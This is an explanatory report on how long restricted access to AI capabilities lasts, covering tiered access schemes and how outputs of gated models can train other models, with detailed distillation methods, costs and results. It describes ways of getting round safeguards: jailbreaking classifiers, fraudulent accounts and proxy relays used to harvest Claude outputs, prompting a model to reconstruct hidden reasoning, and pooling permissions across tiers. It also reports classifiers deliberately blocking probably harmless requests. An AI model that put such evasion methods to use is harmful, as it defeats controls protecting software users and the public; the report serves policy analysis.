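# How long restricted access to AI capabilities lasts when model outputs can train other models

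## What is capability gating, and how can it leak?

Capability gating means limiting who can use an AI capability while the developer keeps the model's weights private. The weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines with whatever restrictions they choose, or none. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and GPT models, keep the weights of their leading models and sell access instead. Customers send requests over the internet to a model running on servers they don't control, and it returns text. The company can therefore choose whom to serve and which requests to answer.

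Developers gate capabilities that are valuable to some people and dangerous in the hands of others by giving access only to approved customers. Computer security is the standard case, because the skill of finding a flaw in a bank's software is as useful to a thief as to the bank. Some kinds of biology are similar. But customers keep the text the model produces, and that text can be used to train another model without access restrictions. Approved customers can also misuse their access or sell it. Gating therefore delays wider access to a capability, and one can try to measure how long the delay lasts.

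### Gating a whole model, or only some subjects

A whole-model gate restricts an entire model to approved organisations or people. Anthropic used one for Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it announced on April 7, 2026 and declined to sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected such skills to spread soon and wanted to give defenders a head start.

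Project Glasswing let eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, use the model to look for security holes in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could do the same. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. On June 2, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Demand far exceeded supply. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

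A domain gate sits on a generally available model and withholds answers on certain subjects from most users. Anthropic moved to this design on June 9, when it released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 to everyone and as Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for signs of cybersecurity work, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier triggers, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5. It also planned a version for biologists with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber ones still on, so one set of weights could serve three groups with different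 permissions. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November, when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as one model under two names.

Unlike a whole-model gate, a domain gate has a fuzzy boundary. Someone has to judge whether each request is dangerous, and the same question about a software flaw can come from a maintainer or an attacker. Anthropic therefore blocked many requests that it knew were probably harmless, a buffer that *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. Users can also try to trick the classifiers, which is known as jailbreaking. Before the launch, outside testers in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that effectively removes the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make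 them slow and costly enough to catch.

The switch from one design to the other was abrupt. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level capabilities to the public would need safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers had "yet to develop". It made the public release seven days later. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement, unless the deliberately broad blocking compensated for the missing safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted the larger turnaround, from a model too disruptive for any existing safeguards to a public version in less than three months.

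A domain gate exposes far more material for training other models than a whole-model gate does, because it leaves the model's general skills on sale. Anthropic said that in sessions with no fallback, Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5. It had earlier attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to strong general coding and reasoning skills. The public can now buy access to those general skills and record the outputs, though this doesn't prove that anyone can rebuild the restricted part from permitted answers.

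A domain gate also doesn't remove anything from the model. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) point out that today's safeguards vary by user only outside the weights, through filters and account tiers that leave the underlying capability intact. They use "capability-gated" more narrowly, for access control built into the weights, and they tried it on a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. It worked poorly on questions held back from tuning, where the suppression of dangerous knowledge fell by half or more, and for cybersecurity the effect reversed.

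### Limits by identity and by country

Either kind of gate needs a way to establish who is asking, and OpenAI designed its programme around that question. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) dates from February 5, two months before Glasswing, and accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex, then OpenAI's most capable model for cybersecurity. The programme was meant to apply baseline safeguards by default and relax them for people who could show that they did defensive work. In August, with *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

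Under OpenAI's terms as of late November 2026, individuals can apply only for Blue. Applicants must be adults on a paid plan, pass an identity check, and sign in with a physical security key, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. Red is for approved businesses. Neither tier removes all refusals, and signing a contract does not guarantee approval. The relaxed safeguards stay off until someone with approval turns them on. OpenAI forbids customers from reselling the access, routing other people's requests through it, or building it into products for outsiders.

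Anthropic has since moved towards the same approach. On October 6 it expanded its own identity-based scheme into three tiers and began moving the Glasswing members into the highest. The table compares OpenAI's terms with those in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Level of access | Who can hold it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard | Any customer | General models with standard safeguards |
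| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra as well; the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber after a separate approval |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Verified individuals and organisations | Mythos models for incident response, malware analysis and checking of flaws |
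| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Mythos models for authorised break-in tests and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | Mythos models for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

Access has widened a great deal since April, when only some 50 organisations could use a Mythos model. Now an independent bug hunter with a passport and a paid subscription can apply to use one with part of the safeguards relaxed, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. The company is stricter about who sees the model's output. A security firm that uses the programme to serve clients needs a separate approval, and its clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Under a managed service, they receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Whatever the rule's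 purpose, it limits how many people have output that could be used to train other models.

Developers and governments can also restrict access based on the country where a customer is based or the customer's nationality. Nationality is especially hard to check online. In June 2026, a US government order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

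### Teachers, students and open weights

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, someone sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and trains the student until it produces similar answers to similar prompts. This doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. Developers routinely and uncontroversially distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

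The dispute is over distilling somebody else's model. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distil Claude in order to train competing models in authoritarian countries, and it gave Fable 5 a classifier to detect such attempts. This is an unusual domain gate because distillation requests can be about any subject. A request for help with a sorting algorithm can come from a student programmer or from a script collecting thousands of answers, and a single request may not show which. Anyone who triggers the classifier still receives answers from Opus 4.8, which can also be used as training data.

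An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer may train it to refuse dangerous requests, but users can retrain it to comply. The developer has no accounts to suspend and cannot recall the copies. If a student model learns a gated capability and its makers publish the weights, no one can restrict access to that capability again.

### The routes out

A capability can end up outside its gate in several ways.

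- Someone trains a student on the gated model's outputs. An outsider can do this with whatever the public version will answer, and a jailbreak enlarges the supply. An approved user could do it with the restricted version.
- An insider, whether at the developer or at an approved organisation, puts legitimate access to an illegitimate use or lets other people in. Unauthorised users did get to Mythos Preview. Insiders can also combine permissions: Vanagas and colleagues show formally that users who pool outputs command everything that any one of them could reach, so a biology laboratory and a security firm that shared their answers would have both sets of safeguards lifted between them.
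- A customer resells access. Some of this trade goes through transfer stations, grey-market relays that pass on requests and hide who is making them.
- Somebody steals the weights. A thief who succeeds has the entire model and no need of a student. But theft defeats the arrangement on which gating rests, that the developer alone holds the weights, and the defence against it is the ordinary work of securing servers and staff. It is a different problem from leakage through access.
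- Another developer builds the same capability independently. Nothing has leaked in this case, and no gate could have prevented it. On June 2 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, which means between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they might release them without safeguards.

These routes are hard to separate in practice. When a rival's model is good at writing exploits, outsiders usually cannot tell how much of the skill came from distillation and how much from the rival's own research. The difference matters for policy because tighter gates would slow distillation but not the research.

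### Durability

The durability of a gate is the time until the same capability is available outside it. A related measure is the lag, the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and its appearing in an open-weight one. The two can differ. If a competitor sells an equivalent model to anyone, the gate no longer restricts access to the capability, even though no open-weight version exists. If the competitor also restricts its model, as OpenAI does with its cyber models, one more company has the capability but the public still does not.

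The answer also depends on which capability is meant. A whole-model gate restricted access to Mythos-level coding and reasoning for nine weeks, from April 7 to June 9. That restriction ended because Anthropic decided to sell them, but the hacking skills stayed restricted.

Even "hacking skills" is too coarse a category. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If the trend held, other models would catch up around November 2026, with the interval running from July 2026 to May 2027. A model that catches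 up could itself be restricted.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. The Glasswing partners reported finding many, but they were also spending far more on the search than before. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it unaided in millions of lines of code, so this does not show that Mythos Preview added nothing. But to the extent that AISLE is right, part of what Anthropic was restricting in April was already available to anyone, so the gate on that part had a durability of zero.

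Most documented distillation drew on models that developers sold to the public, where a collector could open many accounts and gather answers in bulk. These cases are informative about how much a student model can learn from a given set of answers, but they are much weaker evidence of how hard those answers would be to gather inside a restricted tier, where the users are few and vetted and Anthropic keeps 30 days of their traffic.

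## How well can one model learn from another's outputs?

A student model can learn most of a teacher model's measured skill in a subject such as competition maths from a few billion tokens (usually words or parts of words) of the teacher's text. This works best when the student is already competent in the subject and the text includes the teacher's working as well as its answers. Small students gain much less. Almost all published measurements come from teachers whose developers showed the full working. Companies that restrict access to a model's capabilities usually hide its working, so the published results probably overstate what an outsider could achieve with a restricted model.

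### From prompts to a finished student

The best-documented example is Olmo 3, a family of open-weight models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the training data, the code and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. The largest has 32 billion parameters, which is another word for weights. It learned to reason at length mainly by imitating two open-weight Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The process went roughly like this:

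1. **Choose prompts.** The team took most of them from public collections of maths problems, programming exercises, science questions and real chat logs.
2. **Collect answers.** A teacher answered each prompt, and the team saved its reasoning trace (the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer) together with the answer. The main maths set has 16 answers to each question, so its 753,000 examples rest on only about 47,000 questions.
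3. **Filter.** The team threw out unfinished traces, code that failed its tests, and text that repeated itself endlessly. It also removed mentions of other developers, because a student that copies them may introduce itself as somebody else's model. About 2.25 million examples remained.
4. **Fine-tune the student.** In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce example answers. Olmo 3 went through the whole set twice, 45.2 billion tokens in all, which works out at about 10,000 tokens per example.
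5. **Continue with reinforcement learning (RL).** Here the student makes its own attempts at problems, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. Olmo 3 had about 100,000 prompts for this stage, and a shorter stage before it in which the student learned to prefer good answers to bad ones.

Nathan Lambert, who was one of the core developers of Olmo 3, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that finding prompts, especially ones that will also be useful for reinforcement learning later, is now often the hardest part of distillation.

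The steps can also overlap. Ettinger and colleagues mixed reasoning traces from several models into a phase of training before any fine-tuning, so it is hard to say exactly where the imitation starts.

### Matching probabilities or copying text

The word distillation originally meant something more specific than step 4. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, and then picks one. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean proposed in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) that a student should learn to match all of the teacher's probabilities. For a language model, the quantity to minimise is

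$$L_{\text{match}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the text so far, *v* runs over the vocabulary, and *p<sub>T</sub>* and *p<sub>S</sub>* are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign. The wrong options carry information too. An image classifier that sees a handwritten 2 may give a probability of one in a million to its being a 3 and one in a billion to its being a 7, which shows what this particular 2 looks like. Hinton and colleagues also flattened both distributions during training, so that such tiny probabilities would have more influence.

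The second method uses only the text that the teacher happened to write:

$$L_{\text{copy}} = -\sum_{t}\log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the ordinary loss for SFT. Suppose the teacher would continue a proof with "so" 60% of the time, "and" 30%, and something else 10%. The first loss trains the student on all of these probabilities in one example, while the second only trains it to make a single word, perhaps "and", more likely.

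An ordinary API, the interface through which a developer sells access to its model, returns text but not the full set of probabilities that the first loss requires. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert therefore prefers to call today's practice "training on synthetic data".

Withholding the probabilities is a weaker protection than it may seem, because the second loss equals the first when averaged over many samples of the teacher's text. A model trained on the text therefore learns the same thing with more noise, and a buyer can offset some of that noise by collecting more text.

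Hiding the reasoning trace matters more. Many of these studies test models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A student model trained on bare answers would have at most three digits per problem to learn from, and could do little but guess. The trace supplies the missing steps. On a set of 2024 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, including checks and abandoned approaches. Lambert thinks data without the reasoning tokens would be very hard to train on, and says that people collecting the data get these tokens by working around the intended behaviour of the API.

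According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the company never returns the raw reasoning trace. Customers can get at most a summary written by a different model, and Anthropic's newer models omit even the summary by default.

Work is harder to hide when a model does it as an agent on a customer's computer, because that computer has to receive each command to run it. Together, the commands and their results form a worked example, even if the thinking between them is missing.

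### What a training set costs

Lambert puts Olmo 3's SFT set at 20 billion tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists output tokens at $40 per million, down from $50 for Fable 5.1. A set of 20 billion output tokens would have cost $1 million from Fable 5.1 and would cost $800,000 from Fable 5.2. The prompts would add little, since input is cheaper and most questions are short.

That sum is large for a university but very small for an AI company. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model from scratch to the first finished reasoning model would cost $2.75 million at $2 an hour per chip, excluding salaries and experiments on smaller models. Fine-tuning was a small part of this. The team trained four versions at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, for a total of about $74,000 at the same rate. Buying the data at Fable's prices would have cost more than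 ten times as much as training on it.

A closed teacher would cost more than this, because Anthropic charges for hidden reasoning as output. If we assume that four fifths of the tokens were hidden, $800,000 would buy 4 billion tokens of usable text, which would not include the reasoning, the valuable part.

Smaller sets of training examples cost much less. In the best-known case, DeepSeek trained student models on about 4 billion tokens of its own model's outputs, which would cost $160,000 at Fable 5.2's price. A thousand examples of 5,000 tokens each would cost $200 at the same price.

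Generating the data oneself also takes a lot of computing power. According to Lambert, the institute used millions of hours of chip time on a government supercomputer, plus donated cloud credits, to make synthetic data for Olmo 3. The whole training run took about 1.4 million chip-hours. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone", since a laboratory that can't buy or rent enough chips can pay to use somebody else's by the token.

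### What students have learned in the laboratory

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, with open weights and visible traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes six smaller students, which the company made by fine-tuning existing open-weight Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, with no RL afterwards. The table shows the percentage of questions the Qwen students answered correctly on a single try on AIME, on MATH-500, a broader set of competition problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

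| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| 32 billion, RL and no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

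The largest student reached about nine tenths of the teacher's AIME score with less than a twentieth of the teacher's 671 billion parameters. The teacher, R1, uses only 37 billion parameters for any given token, so the saving in running costs is much smaller than the parameter counts suggest. The smallest student beat GPT-4o, then one of the best-known commercial models, on both maths tests, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Small models can apparently learn to solve contest problems more easily than they can store graduate-level knowledge of subjects such as chemistry.

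A student's score depends on which model it starts from as well as its size. A 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student.

These results are relevant to API access only if the students learned from text alone. DeepSeek describes its method as supervised fine-tuning on samples, which is the second loss, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says in a note that the students had access to R1's token probabilities. DeepSeek's account of its own work is the better evidence, and it means someone with only a text interface could have done the same, provided the interface showed the traces.

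#### A thousand examples, or a million

In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made s1 by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. The traces came from Google's Gemini, which displayed them at the time. According to *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), s1 beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition maths by up to 27%.

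A few hundred dollars' worth of text can't replace a large training set. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) showed this by training Qwen models of several sizes on the same 1,000 examples and comparing them with DeepSeek's student models. In each cell, the first number is for 1,000 examples and the second is for DeepSeek's 800,000.

| Student size | MATH | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
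| 1.5 billion | 42.6 / 81.8 | 17.7 / 40.4 | 6.7 / 40.0 |
| 7 billion | 74.0 / 88.2 | 16.7 / 51.5 | 10.0 / 36.7 |
| 14 billion | 79.4 / 90.4 | 41.4 / 55.8 | 23.3 / 58.6 |
| 32 billion | 87.0 / 91.4 | 60.1 / 59.6 | 36.7 / 83.3 |

At 32 billion parameters, students trained on the small set did as well as those trained on the large set on GPQA and nearly as well on MATH, but scored 47 points lower on AIME. AIME scores are imprecise because a year's contest has only 30 problems, and some of the paired students started from different versions of Qwen. Still, the gap is too large to be noise.

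The most likely explanation is that 1,000 examples teach a model hardly any mathematics. They teach it to reason at length and check its work, using mathematics it has already learned. Small models have learned less mathematics, so the examples help them less, and the hardest problems require practice that 1,000 examples can't provide.

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of what more data does. It reports AIME 2024 scores for a series of 7-billion-parameter students: 14.3% with 17,000 training examples, 29.3% with 114,000, 60.7% with about a million and 69.0% with 1.2 million. The recipe also improved from one model to the next, so the additional examples don't explain all of the improvement. In the last step, for instance, the score rose by eight points with relatively few added examples.

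The same project ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find out which parts of the recipe matter. In each, the researchers changed one thing, generated 31,600 examples and fine-tuned the same model. Asking the teacher for many answers to each question worked well, and produced at least 16 times as many examples from the same questions. Drawing questions from one or two good sources worked better than mixing many. Checking the teacher's answers and discarding the wrong ones made no significant difference. If that holds more widely, a collector could train on answers to problems it cannot check.

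The headline comparison may not be reliable, though. Guha and colleagues report that their final OpenThoughts model beat DeepSeek's student of the same size by 20.5 points on GPQA, but they measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2%, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. When Ettinger and colleagues later tested both models in one set-up, DeepSeek's student led on GPQA by 54.4% to 47.6%. The maths gain is real, since the OpenThoughts model led by 17 points on AIME 2025 in the same tests.

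#### The strongest teacher is often not the best

Guha and colleagues also found that QwQ-32B taught better than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on the relevant tests. Lambert says that the leading open projects have struggled to switch to the strongest teachers available, and that the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model. A related paper, also from 2025, *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, paired students of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters with larger and smaller teachers, and with teachers that wrote long or short reasoning.

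In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple fitted equations that predict a student's performance from its size, the amount of data and the quality of the teacher. They found that a better teacher helps only up to a point, after which the student gets worse because the teacher's behaviour is too far beyond what the student can represent. If a teacher already exists, distilling from it beats ordinary training until the student has enough compute and data to do without it, and the compute required grows with the size of the student. The students in the study learned to match the teacher's full probabilities during pretraining, so the equations don't carry over directly to fine-tuning on text from an API.

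This weakens the case for worrying only about the newest model, because restricting access to it withholds little from a student model if an older or smaller one teaches just as well. The exception is tasks that only the newest model can do, which are also the capabilities developers most want to restrict. A weaker teacher can't produce successful examples of those tasks for the student to learn from.

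#### Why an earlier study found mostly style

In 2023, the evidence suggested that imitation transferred little capability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The models copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. Human raters were impressed, but on more targeted tests the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily.

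DeepSeek's student models have since learned from nearly 30 times as much text, and Olmo 3 from more than 100 times as much. The text now includes reasoning traces, which show how to reach an answer as well as how to phrase one. The starting models are also much better. Researchers now concentrate on maths and programming, where a correct method transfers from one problem to the next in a way that facts don't.

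The earlier result is still relevant, however. Gudibande and colleagues found an exception for tasks that the data covered heavily, and distillation is now normally used for such tasks. The small students' weak GPQA scores also look like the same failure to transfer knowledge.

### How much compute does distillation save?

For a company trying to catch up with the leaders, the useful measure is how much compute a teacher model's outputs can replace. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that distillation can probably bring a developer close to the leading models' broad abilities with several times less compute, but doubted that the saving reaches tenfold. A tenfold saving matters because some Chinese companies face a gap of about that size. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

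Learning from another model's outputs can save much more training when the skill is narrow. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek's student models matched models with several times more pretraining on GPQA and orders of magnitude more on MATH. A developer that wants only one dangerous skill would see savings closer to those on MATH, if that skill resembles maths in this respect.

Epoch AI calls its own evidence patchy, and the broad estimate does rest on thin support. Part of that support is that Olmo 3 used one-sixth as many training tokens as the best open models of its size, a difference Epoch AI treats as an upper bound on what distillation saved there. But the main model in that comparison, Qwen 3, may have benefited from distillation too, since Ettinger and colleagues believe that Qwen's smaller models learned from its largest one. The sixfold difference is therefore weak evidence of how much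 distillation saves.

OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet people comparing answers side by side preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But OpenAI, unlike an outsider, can train a smaller model to match the larger one's full probabilities and can use as much data as it likes. The mini models also tend to do worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge.

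So "several-fold" is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement. Epoch AI also warned that the leading companies could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers, which would make it harder to catch up by distillation. It published this warning on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it would restrict Mythos Preview in this way.

### Does reinforcement learning make the teacher less important?

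Lambert and Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, think that public debate exaggerates how much distillation helps Chinese developers. Their main reason is that the best reasoning models now get much of their ability from RL, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Text from another model can't replace those attempts, because it doesn't contain the mistakes that the student model makes or the approaches it could find. Teachers' outputs provide what Millidge calls a cold start. The big gains then come from RL, and a company has to build the practice problems, scoring programs and infrastructure for that itself. Both work for organisations that train on other models' outputs, so they have a stake in this view, just as Anthropic has a stake in the opposite one.

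There is good evidence that RL adds a lot. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that when other groups continued training DeepSeek's students with RL, the smallest student's AIME 2024 score rose from 28.9% to 43.1%, and the 7-billion-parameter student's rose from 55.5% to 69.8%. Olmo 3's largest model scored 73.5% on the same test after SFT and 80.6% at the end of training. Its score rose from 37.0% to 68.1% on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, but by only one point on GPQA.

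Imitation also stops helping at some point. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the student further on traces from Qwen 3 32B, a stronger model on several tests, the student got worse. The same traces helped once the team paired each with a poor answer from a tiny model and trained the student to prefer the trace. A teacher's text can therefore still be useful after simple copying stops working, but the developer has to know how to use it.

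But the same studies show that, for smaller models, RL alone is a poor substitute for training on a teacher's outputs. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by RL alone for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on AIME. The student trained only on R1's outputs reached 72.6%. In DeepSeek's early experiments, RL on two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement. At the Allen Institute, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained by RL alone levelled off at around 50% on AIME, while a related model trained by SFT on teachers' traces reached 69.6% on AIME 2024 and 57.6% on AIME 2025.

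Large models, by contrast, can improve greatly through RL alone. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained this way from its 671-billion-parameter base model, went from 15.6% to 77.9%, about two points short of the finished R1. Millidge cites this as proof that a company can train a reasoning model without a teacher, though less efficiently. That seems right for a company with a strong base model and plenty of chips. But such experiments are becoming harder to interpret, because reasoning traces are now widespread online and may be in any new model's pretraining data. For this reason, Millidge doubts that Microsoft fully succeeded in training a recent model without them.

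#### Getting started on a new subject

The argument is weakest where a student can't yet do a task at all. In the RL method that both DeepSeek and the Allen Institute use, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt *i* gets a score relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the attempt's reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal, no attempt is better than average, and the student learns nothing. Olmo 3's training drops such groups. With eight attempts per problem and a chance *p* of success on each, the probability that a group contains both successes and failures is

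$$1-(1-p)^8-p^8$$

In eight tries, a student with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 0.8% chance of succeeding at least once, while a student with a rate of 1 in 20 has a 34% chance. Worked examples that raise the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20 therefore make each hour of RL about 40 times more productive at the start.

Millidge replies that a developer can generate many attempts with its own model, keep the successes and fine-tune on those. That works if some attempts succeed. If one in 1,000 does and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, finding a success takes about 10 million tokens. A teacher model that can already do the task would provide one for 40 cents at Fable 5.2's price, though without its raw reasoning. Millidge also says that finding the first successes is rarely the bottleneck in practice, which may be true of subjects that many laboratories have worked on for years.

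Lambert accepts the point for new subjects. His example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which the US companies are far ahead. He says a follower could gather some prompts, buy answers from a leading model and use them for a first round of SFT, but that a great deal of work would remain. In his earlier article he wrote that distillation can bring "massive performance boosts" to a lab that lacks a full training pipeline for a skill.

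The case for RL also depends on having a way to score attempts. DeepSeek found SFT crucial for tasks where a reliable reward is hard to define, such as open-ended questions and creative writing. By the same logic, a teacher should matter less for breaking into a test computer, where success is easy to check, than for planning a laboratory procedure, which would be impractical to carry out as many times as RL requires.

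#### Learning from the teacher during practice

On-policy distillation removes the choice between a teacher and one's own attempts. The student writes an answer, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for every token of it. Training then moves the student towards the teacher at the places where they differ:

$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

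where *y* is now the student's text. RL gives one score for a whole attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long. This method gives guidance at each token, and it does so on the student's own mistakes. Lambert says that post-training is coming to depend more on a version with several teachers.

This method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Developers can get these from their own models or from open-weight ones, but an ordinary API to a closed model doesn't provide them. If outsiders could use the method with a closed model, the argument that RL makes distillation less important would largely fail.

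The closest an outsider can get is to have the closed model grade the student's attempts. Lambert thinks this would help little, because such grades are noisy, and that nobody could afford to use Fable that way. Whether it is affordable depends on the size of the RL run. Olmo 3's full RL run used about 2.4 million attempts. If each was 10,000 tokens long and Fable 5.2 wrote 1,000 tokens to grade it, grading would cost around $280,000, roughly as much as the chips for the run. A small laboratory could afford that for a project, but the leading developers' RL runs are much larger, and Lambert is probably right about those.

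An open-weight intermediary would get around the lack of access to the closed model's probabilities. If one developer fine-tuned a large student on the closed model's text and published the weights, anyone could use that student as an on-policy teacher for smaller models. Collecting the closed model's answers, which is expensive and conspicuous, would have to happen only once.

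## Which models have been trained on a rival's outputs, and did it matter?

Some developers say openly that they trained on another company's model. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 on outputs from Alibaba and DeepSeek models, whose weights had been published for anyone to use. In the disputed cases, American companies and officials accuse six Chinese developers of covertly collecting answers from closed models. There is fairly good evidence that several of them did this on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that it made their models a lot better. The best-known accusation, that Moonshot AI built its Kimi K3 model with the help of Claude Fable 5, has a serious problem with its dates.

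### The accusations up to June 2026

The first big dispute followed the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of jailbreaking its API to get reasoning traces that customers were not supposed to see, as Interconnects recounts. OpenAI repeated the charge in February 2026, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting outputs, according to Just Security. Google also disclosed an attack on Gemini that month, which Lawfare puts at 100,000 queries.

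In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the people collecting the exchanges used proxy services.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts were after | How Anthropic identified the company |
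|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers; replies to political questions that would satisfy censors | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Work as an agent, coding, data analysis, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, use of software tools | Metadata, infrastructure and timing that fitted its product plans |

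DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This produces a plausible trace, though not necessarily the reasoning the model had followed. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting Claude's outputs, before the model it was training came out. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

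In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

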